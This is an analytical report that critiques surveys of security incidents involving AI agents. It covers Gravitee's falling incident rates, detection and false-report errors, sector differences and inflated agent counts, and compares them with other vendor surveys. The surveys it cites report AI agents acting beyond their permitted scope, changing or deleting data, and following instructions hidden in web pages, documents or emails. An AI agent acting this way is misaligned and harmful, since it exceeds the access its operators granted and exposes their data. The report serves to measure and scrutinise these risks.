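Gravitee's 900 respondents very likely made errors in both directions. Some would have left out incidents they never heard about or preferred not to mention, which lowers the survey figure, and others would have reported events that were not security or privacy incidents, which raises it. The true share among their organisations is probably above 52% if "incident" covers every leak and every misuse of access, however small. It is probably below 52%, and could be much lower, if the word covers only confirmed events that did harm.

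### How the two errors combine

A simple formula connects the share a survey observes to the true one:

$$\text{observed share} = \text{true share} \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times \text{false-report rate}$$

The detection rate is the proportion of respondents who report an incident among organisations that had one. The false-report rate is the same proportion among organisations that had none.

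Suppose 80% of the organisations had an incident, 65% of those reported it, and none of the others reported one. The survey result would be 0.80 × 0.65 = 52%. Now suppose only 40% had an incident and 90% of those reported it, but 27% of the others reported something that didn't count. The result would be 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.27, or about 52% again. The figure is correct only if the unreported incidents and false reports cancel out. If 90% of the organisations that had an incident reported it, about 11% of the others would have to make a false report.

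A detection rate of 65% is plausible even for organisations that monitor and secure only 57% of their agents, because a respondent needs to know of only one incident to answer yes. An organisation that had five incidents and a one-in-five chance of noticing each would notice at least one about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). The wrong "no" answers will therefore come mostly from organisations that had only one or two incidents.

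### Incidents missing from the answers

Biancotti (2017), in *Cyber attacks*, tried to estimate how many attacks a survey of this kind misses. In a Bank of Italy survey of a random sample of more than 4,000 firms, 30.3% reported at least one attack in the previous year that affected their systems or data. Biancotti suspected that some of the other firms lacked the skill to notice an attack, and that others had noticed one but didn't report it.

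Biancotti used an unrelated question, about a planned EU-US trade deal then in the news, to find firms likely to miss an attack. Respondents who had never heard of the deal reported fewer attacks than others. Biancotti discarded their "no attack" answers and used a statistical model to predict what firms like theirs had experienced. This raised the share attacked from 33.3% of the firms that had answered to 39.7% of all firms. Biancotti then counted every firm that had skipped the question as attacked, which raised the share to 45.2%.

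If Gravitee's respondents overlooked incidents at the rate the first correction implies, and reported none falsely, the true share would be about 62%, not 52%. Applying both corrections would raise it to about 78%. The second is harder to apply because it assumes the worst about every firm that didn't answer, and Gravitee's release doesn't include the number of people who skipped the question. Mistakes by a company's own agents may also be harder to spot than the viruses and intruders Italian firms were looking for in 2016, because the agents' requests look normal.

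In a survey by HiddenLayer (2026), which sells security software for AI, 31% of organisations could not say whether they had had an AI security breach in the past 12 months. If Gravitee's questionnaire offered only "yes" and "no", respondents who didn't know had to guess, and most would probably have chosen "no".

HiddenLayer also found that 53% had withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash. How much this fear affects surveys is less clear, since answers are usually anonymous. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the official *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), suspects that badly hit organisations may be less willing to take part, but has no direct evidence of this.

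### Events that do not belong in the count

Biancotti assumed that false reports were rare, because a firm that believes nothing happened has no reason to claim otherwise. The assumption is reasonable for a question limited to attacks with consequences, but less so for one about any "security or privacy incident" involving an agent.

The best-known critique of cybercrime surveys, Florêncio and Herley's *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), is much harsher. It concludes that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". It mainly criticizes estimates of financial losses. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimated national total. Respondents can't report a loss below zero, so no other answer can offset this.

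Gravitee's incident question doesn't have that problem, because each respondent can move the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point. In slides on the paper, Florêncio and Herley contrast loss surveys with surveys of voting intentions, which have no outliers and in which errors cancel. For agent incidents, though, errors cancel only if false "yes" answers are about as common as false "no" answers, and there is no reason to expect that.

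They also argue that if a crime affects 1% of the population and another 1% habitually lie, about half of the reported cases can be invented. False reports matter much less when the event is common. If half of all organisations had an agent incident, a 1% false-report rate would raise the observed share by only half a point. A false-report rate near 27% would probably have to come from honest respondents who understood the question differently.

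Vague questions make that more likely. Florêncio and Herley point out that unclear categories encourage people to "throw in" experiences the researchers didn't mean to include. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 identity theft survey, one respondent tried to report a $999,999 theft of intellectual property. An executive annoyed by an agent that keeps making mistakes could easily report those mistakes as a security incident.

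*Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (Shostack, 2011), a reply to the paper, made a small exception for surveys about things people know, such as how many staff they employ. Agent incidents only partly fit this exception. A head of technology will know that a database disappeared, but may have to guess whether an agent opened files it shouldn't have.

Herley later co-wrote *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals* (Breen, Herley and Redmiles, 2022), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 11,953 people in the US, partly because victims report too few crimes to the government. The 2011 critique is therefore better read as a demand for careful surveys than as a case against surveys. It also called on readers to give no weight to a survey that does not disclose its method, and Gravitee's release discloses its method only in part.

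The DSIT survey illustrates how much the wording can matter. 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the past year, but only 19% were victims of a cyber crime. DSIT reached the lower figure by asking follow-up questions to exclude real events that did not meet the stricter definition. It removed attacks that software had blocked, as well as accidents such as an employee opening confidential data by mistake. It counted a phishing email only if an employee engaged with it, for example by opening an attachment, or if the attacker had aimed it at that organisation.

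In an official Israeli survey, the drop from firms attacked to firms harmed was even larger. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, analysed 993 firms, of which 46% had to handle a cyber attack within 12 months. That figure included failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the affected firms, or roughly 5% of the whole sample, said they had suffered harm. The true share may be higher, because firms find it hard to estimate what an attack cost them. Neither survey was about agents, so their ratios can't be applied directly to Gravitee's 52%, but the share that suffered harm is probably much lower than that.

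### More revocations than incidents

Of Gravitee's 900 respondents, 58% (522 people) have revoked an agent's access during a live incident, and 52% (468 people) had an incident in the past year. If everyone answered both questions, at least 54 people had revoked access during an incident but did not report one in the past year. The number is higher if some of the 468 never revoked an agent's access.

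If the question about revocation had no time limit, the 54 could have had their incidents before October 2025. That would mean one in eight of the 432 people who reported no incident in the past year had an earlier one. This is plausible, since 88% of respondents in Gravitee's first wave, in December 2025, reported a confirmed or suspected incident.

Gravitee may also have asked about revocation only when a respondent reported an incident. In that case the 58% would be about 271 people, or 30% of the sample, and the conflict would disappear. In the release, Gravitee attributes the figure to "respondents" without restriction, which counts against this explanation. However, Gravitee does not always make clear whom a percentage describes. It also reports that 25% "afterward" held a named person responsible, which presumably refers only to those who had revoked access.

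The word "incident" may also have had a wider meaning in the question about revocation. Suppose the kettle shop's refund agent gets stuck in a loop and sends one customer 300 apology emails overnight. The shop revokes its email access during the live incident, but nobody has seen data or gained access they shouldn't have. The head of technology could truthfully report a revocation and no security or privacy incident. DIGIT accidentally ruled out this possibility by describing the revocations as taking place during a "live security incident", but the word "security" does not appear in that sentence of Gravitee's release.

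Careless answers are a weak explanation for the six-point gap between the two questions. People who say yes to everything add equally to both figures, and people who click at random between "yes" and "no" also affect both in the same way. Random clicking could open a gap only if the questions had different answer options. For example, if the question about revocation offered "once", "several times" and "never", a random click would count as a yes two-thirds of the time instead of half. Even then, more than a third of the sample would have to click at random to produce the whole gap.

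The most likely explanations for the gap are a longer period and a wider meaning of "incident", because neither requires anyone to have answered wrongly. If they explain the whole gap, it is no reason to correct the 52%. But if the revocations all happened in the past year and involved security or privacy, at least 58% of respondents had an incident by their own account.

### Why the sector with the strongest controls reports the most incidents

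Gravitee says financial services has the strongest controls of the six sectors, but it also has the highest incident rate, at 66%, followed by healthcare at 63%. The other four sectors average about 46% if all six are the same size, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Banks and hospitals may be more exposed because their agents work with money and medical records. In a survey about API incidents, Akamai (2026) found that financial services was the most targeted sector. That supports the idea, but a sector that is better at noticing attacks would also rank first. The number of agents does not explain the pattern by itself, because government bodies have the largest fleets in Gravitee's survey but a lower incident rate than financial services.

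Some organisations may also have tightened their controls after an incident, although the figures suggest that the controls came first. Gravitee asked about controls in October 2026 and about incidents over the preceding year. A bank that had an incident in March and tightened its controls in June would be counted as a well-protected organisation that had an incident.

Gandal and colleagues found this pattern in the Israeli data. Each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3-point *higher* chance of an incident, even after they allowed for the firm's size and industry. They attribute this to firms adding measures after an attack and to attractive targets buying more protection. In *SoK*, a paper on measuring cyber risk, Woods and Böhme likewise warn that simple comparisons of security and harm give spurious results.

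To get around the problem, Gandal and colleagues used guidance that Israel's cyber directorate had published in 2017. Firms that had fully implemented it probably had their measures in place before the year the survey asked about. Among firms with all six basic protections, such as strong passwords and up-to-date software, 47% of those that had implemented the guidance had an incident, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. With this correction, each additional measure *lowered* the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For large, exposed firms, having all six basic protections cut that chance from 80% to 42%.

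These estimates are imprecise. If security measures had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least this far from zero about one time in eleven. The estimates may also understate the benefit of security measures, because firms that invest little in security may not notice attacks, as *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, points out. The Israeli and Italian surveys both left out finance and health, the two sectors in question. But the Israeli result is a good reason not to conclude from Gravitee's figures that controls fail to protect banks.

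Better detection in financial services could produce the same pattern even if the true rates were equal. If 75% of organisations in every sector had an incident, a detection rate of 88% in financial services would give 66%, and a rate of 61% in the other four sectors would give 46%. The public sector fits this explanation, since it has the weakest traceability and would miss the most incidents. The first wave fits it less well, because Gravitee found that financial services left 47% of its agents unmonitored, about the same as travel and transport at 46%. The November release doesn't include monitoring figures by sector.

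The identity software company FusionAuth reported a similar puzzle in *New Research Reveals the More Confident Organizations Are in Their AI Security* (2026). Nearly two-thirds of organisations had had a confirmed AI identity breach in the past year, rising to 84% among those that felt most secure. In *We Surveyed More Than 300 Security Leaders on AI Identity*, FusionAuth rejected better detection as the explanation, arguing that the largest firms should then stand out. Instead, the breach rate among confident firms was 95% for those with revenue under $10 million and 76% for those between $500 million and $1 billion.

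The argument has some force, because larger organisations do seem to detect more. Sophos' *State of Identity Security 2026* (2026) found that organisations with 100 to 250 employees were nearly twice as likely to fail to detect an identity attack as those with over 1,000. But FusionAuth split the confident members of a sample of just over 300 into six revenue bands, one of which had only seven people. The bands also leave out all other firms, so they don't show how much higher the breach rate is for confident firms than for others of the same size.

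A detected incident also appears in a survey only if the person answering has heard about it. A hospital that must notify a regulator when patient records leak needs a log of such leaks, and its head of technology probably reads it. In a factory, the engineer who notices an agent's mistake may fix it and tell nobody. The first wave is weak evidence that such habits matter. It counted suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, and the sectors were almost level, with healthcare above 90%, financial services at 88.7% and travel and transport at 87.3%. Perhaps banks and hospitals investigate more of their suspicions and so can confirm more of them, though rates that close to 100% left little room for a gap between sectors.

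If detection and record-keeping explain most of the difference between sectors, the 46% is less reliable than the 66%, and Gravitee's overall figure of 52% is too low. If banks and hospitals actually have more incidents, the difference is no reason to adjust the overall figure.

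## Did incidents fall from 88% to 52% in a year?

The share of firms with incidents probably didn't fall by anything close to 36 points. In February 2026 Gravitee announced that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent incident in the previous twelve months, and in November it reported that 52% of respondents had had one. The description of the incidents and the mix of organisations both changed between the two releases. The two rounds of fieldwork were also ten months apart rather than a year, so the periods that respondents looked back on overlap by about two months.

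Gravitee had already asked about misbehaving agents in a September 2025 survey, before the first wave. In *82% of U.S. Companies Have Seen AI Agents ‘Go Rogue’* (2025), which uses that survey, respondents reported agents acting in an unexpected way, "such as making incorrect decisions, exposing data, or triggering security breaches".

The series has no incident rate for the April 2026 wave. Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026) appears to draw on that wave, although the release gives no fieldwork date. It reports that eight in ten organisations felt pressure to deploy agents before security was fully in place, and that nearly a third of technology leaders were personally uncomfortable with the pace, but it gives no incident rate. Neither does Gravitee's announcement of Gamma, which cites a survey of the same size. An April product release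 does include an incident rate, but it is the 88% from December.

| Fieldwork | Sample | What Gravitee counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 500 technology leaders at firms with 250 or more staff, 250 of them in North America | US firms using agents that saw one act unexpectedly in the past 12 months | 82% |
| December 2025 | 750 technology leaders (500 US, 250 UK) at firms with 250 or more staff | Firms that "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident in the past 12 months | 88% |
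| April 2026 | 750 technology leaders, US and UK | Releases give no incident rate | – |
| October 2026 | 900 technology leaders (600 US, 300 UK), including government | Respondents who had a security or privacy incident in the past year | 52% |

The first two results are already hard to reconcile. Unexpected behaviour includes plain errors, so it should be more common than security and privacy incidents, yet the December figure for those incidents is six points higher. The word "suspected", the British firms or sampling error could explain the difference.

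Luck can't explain the later drop. If both samples had been random, the margin of error on the difference between 88% and 52% would be:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{750} + \frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{900}} \approx 0.040$$

That is 4 points, compared with a fall of 36. The samples were probably not random, but Opinion Matters did the fieldwork for both waves, and any bias that stayed the same would cancel out. Pew's opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average. If the two waves had errors of that size in opposite directions, the errors would account for less than 12 of the 36 points.

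### The word "suspected"

CSO Online quoted the December question, which asked whether the respondent's organisation had "experienced or suspected" an incident. A respondent who had only an unexplained log entry could truthfully say yes. If the October question asked only about incidents the organisation had experienced, the same person should have said no.

The question's wording probably changed, but this is not certain because the November release does not include the October question. Gravitee has dropped "suspected" from its publicity before without changing the survey. In the headline section of its April product release, it wrote that 88% of firms "report security incidents", though the body of the release includes suspected incidents in that figure. Gravitee may also have offered "confirmed" and "suspected" as separate answers in October and published only the first.

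The missing word could explain the whole fall only if 36% of the October respondents had suspected an incident without having had one. That is three-quarters of the 48% who reported no incident, which seems too many.

A survey by Salt Security, which sells API protection, gives some idea of how much counting suspected cases can raise a figure. IT Pro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 33% of Salt's respondents had found an unauthorised or misconfigured MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Including those who only suspected one raised the share to 54%, so about 31% of those who had not found such a server suspected they had one. If the same proportion of the other 48% of Gravitee's respondents had suspected an incident, the October figure would rise by 15 points, to 67%.

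That would explain less than half of the fall. The comparison is rough, because suspecting a hidden server is different from suspecting a data leak. But Salt also asked whether an agent had done something unintended, unexpected or unauthorised in the past 12 months, and only 49.8% confirmed or suspected it. That is far below 88%, even though the question included suspicions and covered a very broad range of behaviour. Something else about Gravitee's December survey probably pushed its figure up.

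### Government and the other sectors

Gravitee's October survey included government, which was not among the five sectors in the December results. In March, Gravitee published incident rates for three of those sectors and said the rate was over 80% in all of them. The release says only that healthcare was above 90%, but Shadow AI Watch, a website about unapproved AI use, gives 92.7%.

| Sector | Experienced or suspected an incident, December 2025 | Agents described as unmonitored, December 2025 | Had an incident, October 2026 |
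|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 92.7% | 42.4% | 63% |
| Financial services | 88.7% | 47.2% | 66% |
| Travel and transport | 87.3% | 46.0% | not in release |
| Telecommunications | over 80% | 49.0% | not in release |
| Manufacturing | over 80% | 50.1% | not in release |
| Government | not listed | not listed | not in release |

The share reporting incidents fell by 23 points in financial services and by 30 in healthcare. Neither sector contains government bodies, so they can't explain these falls. With 150 respondents per sector in each wave, the margin of error on each fall would be about 9 points, so chance can't explain them either.

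Government respondents could explain only a minority of the drop, even under an extreme assumption. Suppose government bodies made up a sixth of the October sample and none of them had an incident. The 468 people who reported an incident would then all be among the other 750 respondents, a rate of 62%, still 26 points below the December figure. If government instead had the same rate as the other three sectors without published figures, about 46%, leaving it out would raise the overall result by only one point.

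### Different respondents

Gravitee does not say that it surveyed the same people both times, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of organisation. The December survey only included organisations with at least 250 staff. If Opinion Matters dropped that minimum in October, the smaller organisations it added probably had fewer agents and fewer incidents. The mix of countries did not change, since two-thirds of respondents were American in both surveys.

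Sources disagree about the size of the first sample. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* quotes a VentureBeat article that attributes the 88% to a survey of 919 executives and practitioners. Shadow AI Watch describes two surveys, one of 919 people in strategic and technical roles and another of 750 senior technology leaders. If the 88% came from the larger group, it would include answers from hands-on engineers, who may hear about problems that never reach a chief technology officer.

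The sector figures appear to come from the smaller survey. If each sector had 150 respondents, the five sectors would total 750, and the percentages would match whole numbers of people: 139 in healthcare (92.7%), 133 in financial services (88.7%) and 131 in travel and transport (87.3%). Shadow AI Watch's breakdown of the larger survey implies about 160 healthcare respondents, and no whole number of people out of 160 comes to 92.7%. If the overall 88% is also from the 750, the other two sectors, telecommunications and manufacturing, must have averaged about 86%.

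A second group could also explain why the incident figure is higher than the adoption figure. According to Shadow AI Watch, 80.9% of technical teams had moved past planning and were testing or using agents, but 88% of organisations had experienced or suspected an incident. If both figures described the same organisations, at least 7% of them experienced or suspected an incident while still planning their own agents. An employee's private agent or a supplier's could have caused some of these incidents. Otherwise, the two figures come from different people, or some respondents said yes without much thought.

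Nearly all the October respondents ran agents that call other agents, so they seem to have been at least as advanced in using agents as the December respondents. More use of agents normally means more opportunities for an incident, so on this measure any change in respondents should have pushed the incident rate up. A shift towards smaller or more careful organisations could still have lowered the rate, but the releases contain no direct evidence of such a shift.

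### Could agents have become safer?

A real improvement would have to be very large. Suppose incidents strike organisations at random and independently, with an average of $\lambda$ per organisation per year. The share of organisations with no incident is then $e^{-\lambda}$:

$$e^{-2.12} \approx 0.12 \qquad e^{-0.73} \approx 0.48$$

The December figure leaves 12% of organisations without an incident, and the October figure leaves 48%. If incidents were spread randomly across organisations, those shares would imply averages of 2.12 and 0.73 incidents per organisation, a fall of about two-thirds in ten months. Real incidents cluster in some organisations, so these averages are only illustrative, but they suggest a proportionally larger change than the drop from 88% to 52%.

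Gravitee's comparisons between April and October 2026 point the other way. The share of organisations running more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16%. If the April sample was 750, as it seems to have been, the margin of error on that change is about 3 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise. Part of it could come from government, where 25% of respondents run more than 150 agents. But if April's sample had no government bodies and October's was one-sixth government, the share outside government still roughly doubled, from 7% to about 14%.

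The share of agents that organisations monitor and secure went from 56% to 57%. Each figure is an average of the percentages that respondents gave, so the margin of error depends on how much their answers varied. If answers typically differed from the average by 25 points, the margin of error on the change would be about 2.4 points. Monitoring could have improved slightly, stayed the same or got slightly worse.

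Respondents also became much less confident. The share who felt "very prepared" for an agent incident fell from 47% to 29%, and the share who believed that current regulation covers the risks of agents fell from 40% to 26%. Both drops are much too large to be due to chance. Even if no government respondent felt very prepared, the figure for everyone else would be about 35%, still 12 points below April's figure. One would not expect these answers if incidents had just fallen by two-thirds. They don't prove that security got worse, though, because people can also lose confidence when they understand a risk better.

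Agents could have become safer without any of these controls improving. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and organisations may have withdrawn the agents that caused the most trouble. Gravitee's releases contain no data on either. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* that agent-related security incidents were still rising, according to Harness, which sells tools for software developers. This makes a general improvement harder to believe, although the number of incidents could rise while the share of affected organisations fell if the incidents were concentrated in fewer places.

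An April incident rate would help separate these explanations, but in November Gravitee compared only the four answers above with the April wave. If the April rate was close to 88% under the old wording, the fall came within six months, between the same two waves as the loss of confidence. If it was already close to 52%, something changed between December and April. Gravitee gave no reason in the release for leaving out the comparison. It may have done so because the question had changed, which would be good practice. A 36-point fall would also have fit poorly in a release about controls failing to keep up.

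### Was it 47% or 53% of agents?

The trend in monitoring over the full ten months depends on what share of agents was unmonitored in December. Gravitee's February and April releases put it at 47%, but CSO Online reported 53%. Quinn's article for DIGIT, *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of ‘Going Rogue’*, says that organisations monitor or secure an average of 47% of agents, which leaves 53% without either.

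Gravitee's estimate of 1.5 million agents "at risk of going rogue" fits its own version better, since 47% of its estimated total of about 3.15 million agents is 1.48 million, while 53% is 1.67 million. But this shows only which percentage Gravitee used, not whether that percentage was correct. The February release also gives the number as "more than 1.5 million" in one place, which fits 53% better.

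The March sector figures also average 47%, but they may not be independent support. If someone at Gravitee mistook the monitored share for the unmonitored one, every sector figure could have the same error.

The press version is probably right. CSO Online had the wording of the incident question and the average number of agents per firm, and Quinn cites findings such as the 14% of organisations that had full security approval for their new agents. None of these details are in the February release, so both writers seem to have worked from fuller results, and they agree with each other. However, nocode.tech's opinion piece *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* (2026) puts average monitoring at 52% and adds that it "barely moved" by April. This is weak evidence because the piece dates the report to the summer of 2026, several months after its release.

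Organisations monitored 56% of their agents in April and 57% later. If the December figure was 53%, coverage hardly changed in ten months. If it was 47%, coverage rose nine points by April and then stalled. Even that rise would be small compared with the fall in reported incidents, and it would have come before the period when confidence dropped.

Gravitee reads its data as showing that healthcare had the best-monitored agents and the most incidents. If the labels were swapped, healthcare monitored only 42% of its agents, the lowest share of the five sectors, and its high incident rate would be less surprising.

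### From 3 million agents to 7.2 million

Gravitee's most widely repeated trend is the growth in the number of agents. Its first estimate was about 3.15 million, based on an average of 36.9 agents at each of 85,250 businesses. By June the figure was 7,239,650, of which Gravitee described 2,445,553, or about a third, as fully autonomous. Mitchell (2026), in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*, writes that respondents "reported" the 7.2 million agents. That would be about 9,650 agents for each of the 750 respondents, so the total must be another extrapolation. Dividing it by 85,250 businesses gives an average of about 85 agents per business.

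The releases do not explain the calculation, but it can be reconstructed from Mitchell's earlier article on the launch of Gamma, which put the number of agents in the UK at 713,130. Dividing that by the 8,250 British businesses in the first estimate gives exactly 86.44, and dividing the remaining 6,526,520 agents by 77,000 American businesses gives exactly 84.76. Two such neat results are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so Gravitee almost certainly took an average for each country, rounded it to two decimal places and multiplied it by the same number of businesses as before.

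The growth from 3 million to 7.2 million comes entirely from the survey average, which rose from 36.9 to 84.9 agents per respondent. Across 750 respondents, that increase of 48 amounts to 36,000 agents. Four respondents who each reported 9,000 more than their counterparts in December could account for all of it, even if the other 746 firms added none.

One large answer can change the national estimate. A respondent who enters 10,000, whether that number is correct, a guess or a typo, adds about 13 agents to the average, which Gravitee's method scales up to 1.1 million agents across the US and UK. Florêncio and Herley objected to surveys of financial losses for the same reason. The median, or middle answer, would hardly change, but the releases do not include it.

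Gravitee's figures suggest that very large fleets might be raising the average number of agents. In April, only 7% of organisations, or about 52 respondents, ran more than 150 agents. If the other 93% still averaged 37 agents, those 52 would need to average about 720 each to bring the overall average to 85. If the others had grown to an average of 60, the large fleets would need to average about 415. The releases don't show which scenario is closer.

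Respondents may instead have chosen from ranges, with "more than 150" as the highest. In that case nobody could have entered 10,000, but Gravitee would have had to choose a number of agents to represent the top range. Counting each fleet in that range as 1,000 agents instead of 200 would raise the average by 56 and the national estimate by nearly 5 million.

The speed of the growth is also unclear. Gravitee said in June that the number of agents "appears to be doubling every six months", and it dated the 3 million to January. But the surveys behind the two estimates took place in December and, most likely, April. An increase from 36.9 to 84.9 in four months would mean the number doubled in a little over three months. In November 2025, Gravitee cited its own forecast that about 1.2 million AI "bots" would enter the US workforce by 2026, but its later figures imply 6.5 million agents there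 by the spring.

If the number of agents had doubled again between April and October, it would have passed 14 million, but the November release includes neither a total nor an average. The share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16%. This is better evidence of growth than either national estimate, because a respondent with 10,000 agents counts no more than one with 151.

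## Do other surveys and measured data agree?

Other surveys support Gravitee's claim that agent incidents are common, but their estimates vary widely. In six surveys by other organisations, between 47% and 88% of respondents reported some kind of incident, breach or unauthorised action, so Gravitee's 52% is towards the low end. Two of the six separate near-misses from more serious cases, and they put the serious cases at 18% and 29%. Official statistics and public incident databases don't measure the share of organisations that had an agent incident, so they can't show which estimate is most accurate.

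Two of the surveys come from the Cloud Security Alliance. In April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 65% of respondents to a survey for Token Security had had an incident. Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) had put the figure at 47%, based on a survey for Zenity. Both sponsors sell security software for agents, and each paid for its survey and helped write the questions.

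The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed large organisations for Cequence Security, and IT Pro covered a survey by Salt Security. The highest figure is in *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which Osterman Research produced for AvePoint, a seller of data governance software. Only one of the six surveys, *The agent security gap*, has no named vendor sponsor, and the technology publication VentureBeat ran it itself.

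| Survey | Date | Respondents | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AvePoint | Published June 2026 | 750 people responsible for data, security or AI, worldwide | At least one of seven types of "security breach due to AI agents" in the past 12 months | 88.4% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | An "AI agent-related" incident in the past 12 months | 65% |
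| EMA for Cequence Security | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more staff | An agent action outside its intended scope, including near-misses | 65% |
| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 organisations with more than 100 staff | A confirmed incident or a near-miss | 54% |
| Gravitee | October 2026 | 900 senior technology leaders | A security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year | 52% |
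| Salt Security | Published 2026 | Over 380 security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected action that was not intended, expected or authorised, in the past 12 months | 49.8% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |

### Why the results range from 47% to 88%

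AvePoint's result is so high partly because choosing any of seven types of breach counted as a yes. The most common type was exposed data, at 50.1%, followed by agents manipulated through malicious or untrusted input, at 49.6%. The list also includes poor logging that made an incident harder to investigate, and "shadow" accounts that nobody manages. Both are weaknesses in an organisation's controls that many people wouldn't call breaches.

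A long list can produce a high total even if no single item is very common. If the seven types of breach occurred independently of one another, the share of organisations with at least one would be:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{7}(1 - p_i) \approx 0.93$$

Here $p_i$ is the share that reported breach type $i$, and it ranges from 7.1% to 50.1%. AvePoint's 88.4% is a little lower, as expected if some organisations are prone to several types. A single question about exposed data would have given about 50%, close to Gravitee's result.

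A survey by 1Password, which makes password management software, shows that the share of people reporting problems with agents depends heavily on what the question counts as a problem. The survey covered 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), close to three-quarters of the developers reported some unintended consequence from agents, which could be anything from an inaccurate output to a data leak. Forty-seven percent had seen an agent do something unintended after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool output. Among developers who used agents, 33% said their company had had a breach or security incident tied to a non-human account with too much access. The 33% figure leaves out agent incidents with other causes, but it may include incidents involving accounts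 that belong to ordinary scripts.

The difference between CSA's two surveys is harder to explain. They had similar respondents and took place only a few months apart. If both samples had been random, the margin of error on the 18-point difference would be about 6.5 points. Token's survey covered any "AI agent-related" incident, while Zenity's covered only security incidents. But Token's respondents don't seem to have reported trivial events, since every incident they described had a material effect on the business. Either they had more serious incidents than most, or the questionnaire had no option for "no effect".

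Zenity's survey also found that 53% of organisations had experienced agents exceeding their permissions, while only 8% of respondents said their agents never did so. The release does not account for the other 39%, some of whom may have been unsure. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, nevertheless called such violations routine for nine in ten organisations.

The results also depend on who was surveyed. In Salt's survey, 14% of organisations used no agents at all. If none of those reported an unauthorised action, the rate among the rest was about 58%. In VentureBeat's survey, 63% of organisations with more than 1,000 employees reported an incident or near-miss, compared with 49% of smaller ones. EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and its figure of 65% is close to VentureBeat's 63%.

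Differences in sector explain less of the gap. About a third of AvePoint's respondents worked in financial services, a third in healthcare and a third in government. Gravitee's incident rates were 66% in financial services and 63% in healthcare. If its rate in government was about 46%, AvePoint's mix of sectors would have raised Gravitee's overall result to 58%, still 30 points short of 88%.

The number of agents may matter more. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows, polled cybersecurity leaders about UK firms and also found that 88% had had an incident. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports that about 89% of the firms ran at least 100 agents. Only 16% of Gravitee's respondents ran more than 150. The firms in ServiceNow's poll therefore had far more opportunities for an incident.

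Broader wording does not always produce a higher figure, though. The security company Proofpoint found that 42% of organisations had a "suspicious or confirmed AI-related incident", according to CIO Influence. That wording includes suspicions and should also cover problems with chatbots and other assistants as well as agents, yet the figure is lower than any in the table. Who was surveyed probably matters at least as much as what they were asked.

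### How many incidents did damage?

EMA's survey gives the clearest answer. According to Global Security Mag, the 29% of organisations that reported a measurable effect include those with operational disruption or reputational damage, as well as those with exposed data or lost money. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) puts near-misses at 35.6%, so more than half of the organisations whose agents acted out of scope caught the problem in time.

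VentureBeat found that 18% of 107 organisations had a confirmed incident and 36% had a near-miss. The 54% in its headline is the sum of these two rounded numbers. Other percentages in its report imply that 19 organisations had a confirmed incident and that 57 had one or the other, which is 53%. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 7 points on the 18%. VentureBeat describes its sample as self-selected and the results as "directional".

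These surveys give a rough idea of how many near-misses Gravitee's 52% might include. About 45% of the affected organisations in EMA's survey suffered damage, and a third of those in VentureBeat's had a confirmed incident. If Gravitee's respondents counted near-misses in similar proportions, between 17% and 23% of them had something worse than a near-miss. If they left out near-misses, as Gravitee's wording seems to imply, the figure stays at 52%, although some of those incidents may have done no measurable harm.

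Salt's results are compatible with the lower range. Of the respondents who had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action, more than four in ten said an agent had changed or deleted data. That is at least 20% of the whole sample, though this includes suspected cases and some of the changes may have been harmless.

CSA's survey for Token Security suggests a higher figure, with data exposure at 61%, operational disruption at 43% and financial loss at 35%. These are most likely percentages of the respondents who had an incident, because the statement that nobody reported "zero material business impact" would make little sense for those who hadn't. If so, about 40% of the whole sample had data exposed and 23% lost money. This is hard to reconcile with EMA's finding that only 29% had *any* measurable damage, especially as EMA surveyed large organisations, which tend to report more incidents.

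### Why similar results are weak support

Six of the seven results in the table are between 47% and 65%. This agreement is only weak evidence that the true rate is in that range, because the surveys may share the same errors. All of them ask people to report on their own organisations, and none of the sponsors or publishers gives evidence of having drawn a random sample. Every survey except VentureBeat's was paid for by a company that sells related products.

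Averaging several surveys reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share:

$$\text{error of the average} = \sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

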